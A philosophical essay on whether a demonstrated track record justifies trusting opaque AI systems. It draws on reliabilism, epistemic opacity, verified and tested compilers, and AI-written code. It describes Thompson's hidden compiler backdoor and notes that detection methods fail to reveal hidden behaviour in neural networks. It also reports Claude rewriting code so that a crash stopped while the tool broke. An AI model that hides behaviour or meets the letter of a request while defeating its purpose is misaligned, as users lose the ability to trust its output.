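# Is demonstrated reliability enough to justify trusting an AI system?

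## Trust, justification and systems nobody fully understands

People now take answers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on medicine, science and engineering, often without being able to follow how the system reached them. Whether a system's good record justifies believing its answers is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable.

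During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson looked for existing drugs that might help patients. They used BenevolentAI, a system that searches a large store of biomedical data and research papers, and it picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The team could display some of the grounds for this as a graph linking baricitinib to proteins involved in the virus's entry into cells and in immune signalling. But the graph was a summary, and the researchers had to decide what to do with the answer even though nobody could have gone through every operation that produced it. The philosopher Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, asks whether they were justified in believing that baricitinib was a medically valid answer, and what supported their view that the system was reliable for this purpose.

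### Justified is not the same as true

Clinical trials can settle whether baricitinib helps patients, but whether someone is justified in believing that it does is a separate question. In Durán's sense, a belief is justified if the person formed it properly. A researcher who picked baricitinib off a list on a hunch might have chosen the right drug, but her belief would then have been true and unjustified.

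A belief formed in a normally reliable way can also be false. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dragonflies, which use polarised light to find water. Oil polarises light far more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. If we suppose that a dragonfly has beliefs, its belief that there is water below is false, even though it formed that belief in a way that normally serves dragonflies well. Richardson's team wanted a true answer, but when they had to decide, they could only ask whether they had reached their answer in a good way.

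Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that whatever justifies it must lie within the believer's own perspective. On one standard version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, the believer must be able to access it by reflection. Externalists deny that justification depends only on the believer's perspective. Suppose two pharmacologists with the same training, memories and evidence see the same recommendation on a screen, but one is using a sound system and the other a system with an unnoticed fault that happened to give the right answer this time. For an internalist, the two are equally justified because their perspectives are the same. An externalist can hold that only the first is justified. A view still counts as externalist if it makes justification depend partly on the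 believer's reasons and partly on facts about the machine. Both views face difficulties. Externalism can explain why justified beliefs are likely to be true, as Vahid (2017) grants in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, but it does so by losing sight of the subject's perspective.

### Epistemic opacity

The difficulty with computers in particular is called epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a time t if and only if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity on this definition is always relative to a person, and one relevant step that she does not know is enough to produce it. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for her to know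 all of those elements.

Large computations are usually contrasted with mathematical proofs. Humphreys mentions proofs only in passing, to point out that a step one reader needs may be trivial to another. Durán (2025) explains in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that mathematicians can, and often do, justify a theorem by surveying its proof, but that nobody can justify the result of a large computation this way.

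Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the idea of surveying more precise. They call a justification surveyable if and only if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time, and how much is too much depends on who is checking. They then rewrite Humphreys's definition, so that a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them. Access alone would not help her much, since she might have a printout of every step and never finish checking them. Their example of a process that is not opaque is a tiny machine-code program that displays "hello world", written by someone who knows the processor's circuits and can account for everything that happens when it runs.

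Julian Newman has argued that opacity is just a sign of bad engineering, and that well-designed software, built in clean modules, is not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because engineers deliberately hide the details of one level from people working at another. Even if Newman is right about conventional software, his remedy does not carry over well to current AI. Most current AI is built on neural networks, which have no modules that a programmer wrote for the task. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network produces the right outputs on a body of examples.

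Humphreys traced opacity to speed. In a 2004 passage that Durán quotes, he suggests that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Slowing down a neural network would help much less, because a person could follow every multiplication and still not understand why those particular weights yield good answers.

The makers of an AI system do not understand it much better than its users do. Smart and colleagues describe practitioners who try one arrangement after another until something performs well, then cannot say why that one worked. They cite a 2017 conference talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi likened machine learning to alchemy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, makes a similar complaint about deep learning (the training of large neural networks). He says it gives the right result most of the time, but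 when it goes wrong, its users cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the environment.

The number of developers adds to this. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA that a police officer might use to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have worked on its AI components, and the officer cannot see how well they tested their work.

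If justification required surveying the steps, nobody would be justified in believing the output of such systems, or most results in computational science. Durán and Formanek think this is too much to give up, so they drop the requirement. Scientific instruments provide a precedent of sorts. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

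### What "trust" can mean

A person who says she trusts an AI system may mean that she believes its output, or that she acts on it without checking it. Or she may mean something closer to the trust she has in a friend or a doctor, whose failure could be a betrayal.

A person can easily believe an AI system's output and still not act on it unchecked. A radiologist, for example, can believe a system's reading of a scan and order the biopsy anyway. People can also act on an output without quite believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's account, on which relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen, and a person can do that while having doubts.

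Software developers have lately been moving from checking AI-written code to trusting it because of the AI's track record, some of them uneasily. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line written by his coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on request, even for software that other people will use. He expects the agent to get a routine component right, such as one that queries a database and returns the results, because it keeps getting such things right. He compares this with using another team's image-resizing service without reading its code. The comparison bothers him because the agent, unlike the other team, is not accountable for its work and has no professional reputation to protect.

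Programmers can check code without reading it. Robert C. Martin, a well-known writer on programming, announced in July 2026 that he did not read any of his agents' code and instead put it through a long series of tests and quality measures, so he was not taking it on trust. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses the announcement and adds that Martin has since retracted some of this.

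Willison's discomfort about reputation belongs to the fuller sense of trust, which most philosophers take to be reliance plus something more. Annette Baier's test is that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that a doctor may have goodwill towards a patient but an AI system has none, which makes the system much like the clock. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), some philosophers have adapted theories of trust to apply to AI. Others regard the idea of trustworthy AI as a conceptual mistake. A record of correct answers is relevant to whether to believe a system and whether to act on its outputs unchecked, but it is hard to see how any record, however long, could give it goodwill.

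### The thesis and its rivals

For decades, programmers have trusted the output of compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions for the machine, in the first two ways. They run this output and hardly ever read it. A developer at Mechanical Orchard, a software company, says this is because compilers have done what people wanted a great many times and have not done anything bad in a very long while. LWN reported in 2025 that the Linux developer Sasha Levin already regards large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, as the next generation of compiler.

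The reliabilist position extends the same reasoning to AI systems generally. It holds that if there is adequate evidence that a system is reliable, and that evidence covers the domain a task belongs to, a person is justified in believing the system's outputs in that domain and acting on them without checking each one. On this view, that is so even if nobody understands how the system produces its outputs. A system is reliable if it tends to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases, and a domain is the range of tasks, inputs and conditions for which someone claims that reliability.

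This is a claim about what is sufficient. Somebody who has worked through a proof, or confirmed an answer by another method, can be justified in believing the result without any track record. Durán's working definition is stronger. He counts a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, which makes reliability necessary as well. A reliable algorithm, in his sense, must give true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have built and maintained it using "reliability indicators" such as formal methods, performance measures and expert competence.

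The thesis also requires evidence that a system is reliable, whereas some externalists require only that it be reliable. In Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, from which Durán's theory descends, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. This is little help to the police officer outside the bomb laboratory, who can't check the robot independently and may see the same message from a reliable robot as from a faulty one. Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek do ask for explicit reasons to think a process reliable, and they call the resulting theory a hybrid of external and internal justification. The thesis is a hybrid in the same way. It leaves open the important question of whether the officer must hold the evidence herself or a body that certifies robots can hold it on her behalf.

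The evidence need not concern the system's inner workings. Durán calls transparency "internal" because it locates justification inside the algorithm, in the path that led to the output. He calls his own approach "external" because it bases justification on methods, measurements and expertise outside the algorithm. This distinction differs from the one between internalists and externalists, despite the similar terms. A doctor who has read a sound validation study of a diagnostic system has reasons that lie outside the algorithm and are fully accessible to her. So an internalist could reject the demand for transparency and still insist that the doctor have reasons.

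Every record of reliability comes from a particular domain. Willison's evidence comes from straightforward programming jobs, and he worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment one day. The dragonfly's method works over ponds but fails over oil. People limit their trust in one another in the same way. A patient who trusts her surgeon to operate has no reason yet to trust him with her savings.

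The thesis has three main rivals. Internalists object that people must themselves have good reasons for what they believe, so a system's reliability cannot justify their belief on its own. Smart and colleagues accept reliability as a ground for belief, but hold that some high-stakes decisions also need a moral justification, which has to come from human procedures around the machine. Others would rather check the outputs than trust the system at all. For example, *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, recommends reviewing and testing whatever a language model writes and developing tools that can prove the code keeps its intended behaviour.

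## What trust in a compiler rests on

Programmers run compiled code without reading it. How good a precedent this is for trusting AI systems depends on their reasons for trusting the compiler.

### What a correct compiler does

A compiler starts from a source program in a language such as C, and the machine code it produces has to behave as that program says. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, makes this exact. A program's behaviour, in Leroy's sense, is whatever an outside observer could notice: whether the program stops or runs forever, and what it reads and writes on the way. A program can also "go wrong", which means that it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Let S be a source program, C the compiled code and B a behaviour, and let S ⇓ B mean that S runs with behaviour B. A compiler Comp is correct if the following holds for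 every S and C, and for every B except going wrong:

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

So if the source program has a proper behaviour and the compiler produces code, the code behaves in the same way. A compiler that rejected every program would meet this definition, as Leroy notes, though it would be useless. The definition also doesn't cover programs that go wrong, which is a large exemption in C. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, including adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold.

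Applying this definition requires a specification, which for C is the written standard that defines what programs mean. The specification is one of at least five grounds for trusting a compiler. Developers also run large test suites on it, millions of people use it, and some people understand its code. Its faults are usually reproducible, so users can report them and developers can fix them. The developer at Mechanical Orchard attributes trust in compilers to their long good record, which these other grounds helped to produce.

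Programmers had much less reason to trust early compilers. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that they had bugs, particularly when optimising programs, and that every vendor's compiler had its own quirks. When a program didn't work as expected, programmers read the assembly code, the human-readable form of the machine instructions. People wanted programs to behave the same way on different machines, which then led to language standards.

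### How reliable compilers are

Nobody knows the right output for a randomly generated program, so Yang and colleagues tested compilers by comparing them with one another. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program that avoids undefined behaviour and ends by printing a checksum of its variables. A test harness compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more the majority usually shows which. The method would miss a fault that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

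"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two most widely used C compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong code. A crash does fairly little harm because the programmer sees it at once, but a miscompilation can sit unnoticed in a program that otherwise works. For instance, the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned "true".

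A count of bugs is a poor measure of how often they strike, so Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code at a rate of 0.0054%, or about 54 in a million, and LLVM 2.8 at a rate of 0.0002%, or about two in a million. LLVM 2.4, a few releases earlier, had a rate of 7.5%. Some of LLVM's improvement probably came from its developers fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so the low rate for version 2.8 may overstate its reliability on other programs. Random programs are also unlike the ones people write, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary programmer will meet a bug. Yang and colleagues did count eight times that application developers independently ran into wrong-code bugs that Csmith had found, and they call that count very conservative.

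All these bugs had got past the compilers' own test suites. It seems that unusual combinations of features triggered them in code that the suites had already covered. Yang and colleagues had guessed that the suites left large parts of the compilers unexercised, but adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite raised the share of code lines that the tests exercised only from 75.13% to 75.58%.

After fifteen more years of repair, researchers are still finding bugs in GCC and LLVM. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) combined over half a million functions, which a language model had adapted from real open-source projects, into test programs. These exposed 66 bugs in the two compilers, including 30 miscompilations, and developers had already fixed 56 of them. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 122 bugs in the same compilers after a 72-hour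 run, and developers confirmed 106. The tool looks for crashes, so this result provides little evidence about silent errors. *GapForge* (2026) reported another 12 failures in GCC 14.3.0 and LLVM 19.1.0, including four silent miscompilations.

The compiler engineer Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, used AI agents instead. In three days, a testing tool that the agents had written found 40 programs that NVIDIA's compiler ptxas miscompiled. Lebar then asked agents to look for bugs by reading the part of LLVM that produces code for x86 processors, and they reported almost two plausible bugs a minute. The agents were sometimes wrong, and Lebar had examined only about a fifth of the x86 reports. But one of the LLVM bugs he examined could, on rare occasions, corrupt data, and an engineering team might need months to trace the cause.

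Compilers contain many bugs, but programmers are still mostly right not to read the machine code. One reason is that the bugs tend to occur in unusual combinations of features, while most people write ordinary code. Another, according to Leroy, is that teams test the compiled program, so their tests can catch the compiler's mistakes as well as their own. Programmers who say they trust the compiler are therefore usually relying on later checks too. Where testing alone is not enough, they trust it less. Leroy reports that makers of safety-critical software turn off the compiler's optimisations and review the assembly code by hand. The compiler example therefore supports the reliabilist's case less than it seems to, because it includes few cases in which people stake something serious on a compiler's record alone.

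### A compiler with a proof

Leroy's approach for critical software was to prove the compiler correct. His compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into assembly code, with a proof that the translation satisfies the definition above. Coq, a proof assistant, checked each step of the proof. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three quarters of them for the proof.

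A proof like this covers every program the compiler accepts, including programs no tester would think to write. Leroy lists four things that users must still trust: the formal descriptions of the source and target languages, the parts of CompCert outside the proof (such as the parser), the tools that turned the Coq text into a runnable compiler, and Coq itself.

Yang and colleagues then tested CompCert with Csmith, and the bugs they found closely match this list. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unproved front end. For the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should always equal 1, CompCert 1.6 generated code that returned 0. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. In response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and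 colleagues had tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the version then under development. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

People who trust GCC generalise from past cases to new ones, whereas people who trust CompCert have an argument that covers all cases. Six CPU-years of failed attempts to break the compiler suggest that this argument has few flaws. CompCert's users can therefore leave the machine code unread, as GCC's do, and be justified without relying mainly on a track record.

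### Hidden behaviour

Someone could also make a compiler misbehave on purpose. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide malicious behaviour in a compiler so that nobody can find it by reading the compiler's source code. The trick works because a C compiler is written in C, so people use an existing copy of the compiler to compile the next one.

Thompson makes two additions to the compiler's source. The first makes the compiler insert a back door when it compiles the login program, so that a password known to Thompson opens any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this. The second makes the compiler insert both additions whenever it compiles its own source. Thompson compiles the altered source once and then deletes both additions from it. Compiling the clean source with the altered executable still produces another altered executable, and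 the same happens with every later version.

Thompson concludes that no amount of scrutiny of source code will protect people who use code they have no reason to trust. His example is at least as much of a problem for anyone who relies on a track record. The doctored compiler translates every program properly except two, so its users would see years of excellent service. That would be real evidence of reliability, but it wouldn't extend to those two programs, which somebody had rigged the compiler to mistranslate.

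Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents a way to detect the attack. In the simplest case, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independently built compiler. The new executable should do the same job as the suspect, since both are supposed to implement the same source, but its instructions will differ because different compilers generate different code. The tester then uses the new executable to compile the source again. If the suspect has no hidden code, the result should match it bit for bit. If it does, the two will differ, unless the attacker has planted the same trick in the second compiler. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small compiler he had deliberately corrupted.

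Passing this test shows that a compiler's source code accurately represents its executable, which makes reading the source useful again, but it does not show that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler mentions that a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled, which his method would not typically catch.

A neural network has no comparable text that states what it does. If someone retrained a model from the same data and got exactly the same weights, she would confirm where the weights came from, but she would still have no such text to read. Wheeler's method is therefore little help to someone who worries about hidden behaviour in an AI system.

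### The dispute over AI-written code

Some people see language models as the next generation of compiler, turning English into code that nobody needs to read. The Mechanical Orchard developer discusses Steve Yegge, who says he has never looked at the code of his own program Beads, which has 225,000 lines and tens of thousands of daily users. The developer is willing to trust Beads about as much as most other open-source software, because of those users rather than the model that wrote it. The developer has much less trust in code that a model has just written for one person, since that person is the first to run it.

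To trust the next thing written by the model that wrote Beads, a person needs a record of the model's output in general, not just evidence that Beads works well. Kate Spinney, a colleague of the developer, has proposed a test. She will be happy to stop reading a model's code once she has spent five hours reading a large amount of its earlier code and found nothing she wanted to remove or change substantially. The developer calls this the Kate test and expects language models to pass it eventually, but was still reading every line at the time of writing.

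Trail of Bits thinks the comparison fails for a different reason. A compiler's one job is to preserve a program's meaning while changing its form, and one that changes the meaning has a bug. A language model first has to work out what a request means. "Fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify what counts as fixed, or which security properties the repair must preserve.

An enthusiast might reply that people can give a model unambiguous input, and Trail of Bits tries to show that even this fails. Its example is a C function:

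```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Three leading models of December 2025 all translated it into Python in the same way:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

On most current machines, the largest value a C `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647. If n has that value, the addition overflows, and the C standard leaves the outcome undefined. Python's integers have no fixed maximum, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. Trail of Bits concludes that the translation changed the program's meaning, and complains that none of the models detected this.

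By Leroy's definition, though, the translation is correct. Both functions return the same number for every n except the largest. For that n the C program goes wrong, and the definition does not restrict what the translation does then. It would therefore not be a bug for a C compiler to produce code that behaves like the Python version.

Whether the Python translation is correct depends on which specification one applies. CompCert's version of C gives signed overflow a definite result that has to fit into an `int`. The number 2,147,483,648 does not fit, so under that version the Python translation is wrong for exactly one input. Trail of Bits also imagines a developer who had looked at the assembly code and come to depend on what her compiler did on overflow. A Python translation would not preserve that behavior, but the next release of her compiler might not either. Yang and colleagues report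 that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1)>x` as true for every x, while computing the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. Compilers preserve what the standard defines, which does not include a programmer's unwritten expectations.

The increment function is therefore a poor example of a language model failing where a compiler would succeed, and Trail of Bits has a better one. Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, crashed when a developer ran it. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a recursive function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, on a computer that treated such names as identical. If the request was to stop the crash, the new code satisfied it, but the code was still wrong by a standard that everyone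 involved would have accepted and nobody had included in the request.

When the source language is English, there is no equivalent of S ⇓ B in Leroy's definition, because no document specifies the behaviour that a request describes. This makes the model's record harder to define. Yang and colleagues needed only programs with a single meaning and a way to compare outputs to count a compiler's failures. If the request is "fix the authentication bug", somebody has to judge whether the model failed, and two competent people may disagree.

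### Repeatable and reliable

Many people think compilers differ from language models in being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Loukides, borrowing a phrase from the programmer Kevlin Henney, argues that programmers need a "repository of determinism", some layer that specifies exactly what the computer will do. A language model asked twice for the same program will probably write two different ones. Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its output varies, does not solve this, because a small change to the request or an update to the model can still change the whole program.

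But a repeatable result can still be wrong. The Ubuntu version of GCC treated 1 as greater than 255 every time, at every level of optimisation. And random processes can be extremely reliable. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime, picks numbers at random and uses each of them to look for evidence that the large number is not prime. A single round lets a non-prime through with a probability of at most 1/4. After 20 independent rounds, the probability is at most (1/4)²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Web browsers, as Mechanical Orchard's developer notes, compile the code of web pages while it runs and may produce different machine code for the same loop on different occasions, yet hardly anybody trusts them less for that.

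A program written by a random process need not behave randomly. Once a developer saves code that a model has written, the code stays the same until somebody edits it, and she can test and debug it like any other code. Loukides's worry applies to people who discard the code and regenerate it from the prompt each time, as the comparison with compilers suggests they should.

Determinism helps people find out whether a system is reliable and make it more so. Csmith's method requires deterministic compilers, since otherwise a disagreement between them might be due to chance. Wheeler's method also requires the compiler that built the suspect compiler to be deterministic. When a fault can be reproduced on demand, a user can reduce it to a few lines and send it to a developer, who can fix it and add a test to keep it from returning. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, an essay from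 a company that builds programming languages, emphasizes that the owner of an ordinary code generator can fix it when it produces bad output, so it improves over time, whereas the user of a language model has to keep supervising it. The model's makers can retrain it, but that changes weights the model also uses for other tasks, and nobody can be sure in advance that its performance on those tasks won't get worse.

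### Which grounds carry over

An AI system's work can be checked against a specification whenever the task has one. When a language model translates C into assembly code, correctness means the same thing as it does for GCC, and people have measured it. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) reports that general-purpose models could compile only simple programs and failed on most others. *LEGO-Compiler* (2025), which has the model translate a program in small pieces, correctly compiled over 99% of a large collection of C code. Models have improved a great deal since, but an error rate just under 1% would still be almost 10,000 in a million, compared with GCC's 54 in a million on Csmith's harder programs in 2011. Most of what people ask of AI has no specification, so no such comparison is possible.

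Testing carries over too, along with its weaknesses. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 AI agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, which had guided its construction. Someone then tried it on 101 programs from Csmith, which had not been used to guide its construction, and it miscompiled 14 of them.

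Later testing of the same compiler was more encouraging. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, tested it with YARPGen, another random program generator. Each time the compiler miscompiled a program, Regehr reduced the program to a few lines and asked an AI coding agent to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith, which had not been used to find those 11 bugs, produced no further miscompilation. How much a run without failures proves is a statistical question. Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that neither tool covers.

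GCC and LLVM became reliable through the same process on a larger scale, and it worked here because the AI had produced an ordinary program. Reporting and fixing bugs works for the code that AI systems write, but much less well for the systems themselves. A developer can correct a faulty line in a compiler, whoever wrote it, without changing anything else, but she can't correct a model that way when its answer misleads her.

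A large number of users does less to justify trust in a language model than in a compiler. A language model may have far more users than GCC, but many of them have no standard to check its answers against, and they don't complain about a wrong answer that looks right. Compilers have the same problem with silent miscompilations, which is why bugs survived in GCC until somebody built a tool to look for them. Mechanical Orchard's developer also points out that models change without a changelog, so last year's experience may be with a different system, though often one worse than the current model.

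The last ground, that people understand the code, does not currently apply to neural networks. It is less clear how much that matters. Regehr did not try to understand the AI-written compiler and says he doesn't want to, yet he got good evidence that it was right over the range his tools cover. However, the coding agent had two reference compilers to work from, GCC and LLVM, and Carlini's agents had also checked their work against one of them. People have spent decades learning to understand and repair both.

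## The case that reliability is enough

Regehr had good grounds for relying on a compiler he had not tried to understand. People rely on their own eyes and memories in a similar way, and the philosophical case for trusting opaque systems starts there. A woman who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is coming, although she can't explain how her eyes and brain turn light into that belief. She is also justified in believing that she had toast for breakfast, though she probably knows even less about how memory works. If people had to understand a process before they could rely on it, hardly anyone would have any justified beliefs.

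### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain what makes a belief justified without using words like "evidence" or "reasonable" that already assume an answer. He argues that some older proposals fail because they ignore what caused the belief. Under one, a belief is justified if the believer is incapable of doubting it. But during Watergate, someone might have been so in awe of the presidency that he could not doubt Nixon's honesty, whatever came out, and that would not have justified his belief. Under another, a belief is justified if it is impossible to hold it and be wrong. Anyone who believes a mathematical truth meets this condition, even if he reached it through confused reasoning.

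Goldman proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. His reason is that good causes of belief, such as perception, memory, introspection and sound reasoning, mostly lead to true beliefs, while bad ones, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to false beliefs. Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpsed it in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes about things they see close up. The process does not have to be perfect, but Goldman does not say how reliable it must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says only that it must be right well over half the time.

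Reasoning and memory can only be as good as what goes into them, so Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. His theory then has two parts:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs, such as perception.
- A belief is also justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process working on beliefs that are themselves justified.

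On Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified depends on its history. A person may have learned something from excellent evidence years ago and since forgotten the evidence. She could not defend the belief now, but on this theory it is still justified, because memory has preserved its original justification.

Applying this to computers requires a step Goldman did not take. With some hesitation, he limited belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. On that view, a diagnostic program is not part of the process that produces a doctor's belief. The process is more like reading a screen and accepting what it shows. Its reliability depends on which screens one counts, an instance of what philosophers call the generality problem. Durán and Formanek avoid Goldman's limit by treating the computer itself as the reliable process.

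### Frequency and propensity

A process's "tendency" to produce true beliefs can mean a frequency or a propensity. The frequency is the share of the beliefs it actually produces that are true. The propensity is the share that would be true across the cases that could realistically come up, including ones that never do. Suppose a hospital uses a program to diagnose 500 patients, none of whom has a certain rare disease, and the program is right about all 500. Its frequency of success is perfect, but if it would have missed every case of the rare disease, its propensity to be right about the patients the hospital could realistically see is less than perfect.

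Goldman left the choice open because he thought people ordinarily assume the two figures roughly agree. Durán chooses propensity. He follows the philosopher William Alston, who considers a method reliable if it would usually give good results if an appropriate range of cases came up.

Propensity matters more than frequency to anyone deciding whether to trust an AI system, because they want to know how it will do in the next case. Nobody can observe a propensity, so people have to infer it from a track record, which is a frequency. They can get this badly wrong, as users of Thompson's doctored compiler would. Someone also has to decide which range of cases is appropriate.

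Neither measure removes a difficulty that Goldman raised himself. In a world where a benevolent demon made people's wishes come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but many people would hesitate to say that it justified anyone's beliefs. Goldman suggests three responses and is not sure which is best. The beliefs might be justified after all, only success in an environment that nobody has manipulated might count, or people might judge imaginary cases by which processes are reliable in the real world. The demon is less of a problem for the view that reliability has to be demonstrated. If people in that world had kept a careful count and found that their wishes nearly always came true, they would have a good reason to expect the next one to come true.

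### Doing without an explanation

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, and the effect on patients justified using them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong. Researchers also had reason to hope that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In the trial, those who took them developed more lung cancer than the control group and died at a higher rate. When people know only part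 of how a system works, careful testing can be a better guide than a plausible account of why something should work.

A diagnostic AI system differs somewhat from a drug. A randomised trial shows that a drug improves patients' health, whereas an accuracy test shows only that a system's answers match the correct ones, and patients may or may not do better when doctors follow them. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, while a company can replace the model behind its product overnight. These differences are reasons to test AI systems more thoroughly and more often, but not to demand an explanation of how the systems work.

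People who demand an explanation may end up relying on a track record anyway. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, consider programs that explain other programs, for example by displaying a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced a diagnosis. A doctor needs some reason to believe that the heatmap shows what the diagnostic program really did. If she has to see inside the explaining program too, she will need another program to explain that one. If the explaining program's record of accuracy is enough to justify accepting the heatmap, it is hard to see why the diagnostic program's record should not be enough to justify accepting the diagnosis. This is a good argument against explanations that come from a separate program, but it has less force against a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short list of rules.

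Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to interpret a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. In Shen's framework, a user first draws up a "trust contract", which states what she wants the model to do, on what data, and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness for her is then a probability:

P(S = 1 | B)

S = 1 means that the model fulfils the contract, and B is all the evidence a person has about its behaviour. Someone who can run the model whenever she likes, on any data, can collect as much of this evidence as she needs without looking inside it. So interpretability is not necessary to justify trust, and it is not sufficient once a model becomes complicated. Programmers test even code they have read and understood, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned people about bugs in his code because he had only proved it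 correct, not tried it.

The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition, because Shen defines trustworthiness in terms of behaviour. It also assumes that the user has suitable cases to run. A hospital cannot test a system on a disease that has not appeared yet, and Shen accepts that users must then infer how a model will behave from other evidence, which can include evidence from inside it. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis of an image classifier found that it recognised chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. It might have done well on ordinary test photographs, since the sauce often comes with a spoon, but anyone who knew about the spoons could predict that it would miss the sauce when there wasn't one. Shen's claim that being able to run a model is necessary for trust is too strong, because Shen also concedes that knowledge of a model's internals can be enough when the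 model and the contract are simple. Such knowledge seems to help users decide whether to trust a model to the extent that it helps them predict what the model will do, and a reliabilist can accept this more modest claim.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Their formula amounts to this:

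if m leads S to believe p at t, then S is justified in believing p at t.

S is a person, t is a time, p is a proposition about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. The proposition can be specific (the Arctic will warm as theory predicts) or general (the results are accurate enough for their intended use). The formula is Goldman's, restricted to simulations.

The formula gives no way to tell whether a simulation is reliable, so Durán and Formanek add four sources of reliability. They consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. A program can pass verification but fail validation if the equations are wrong.

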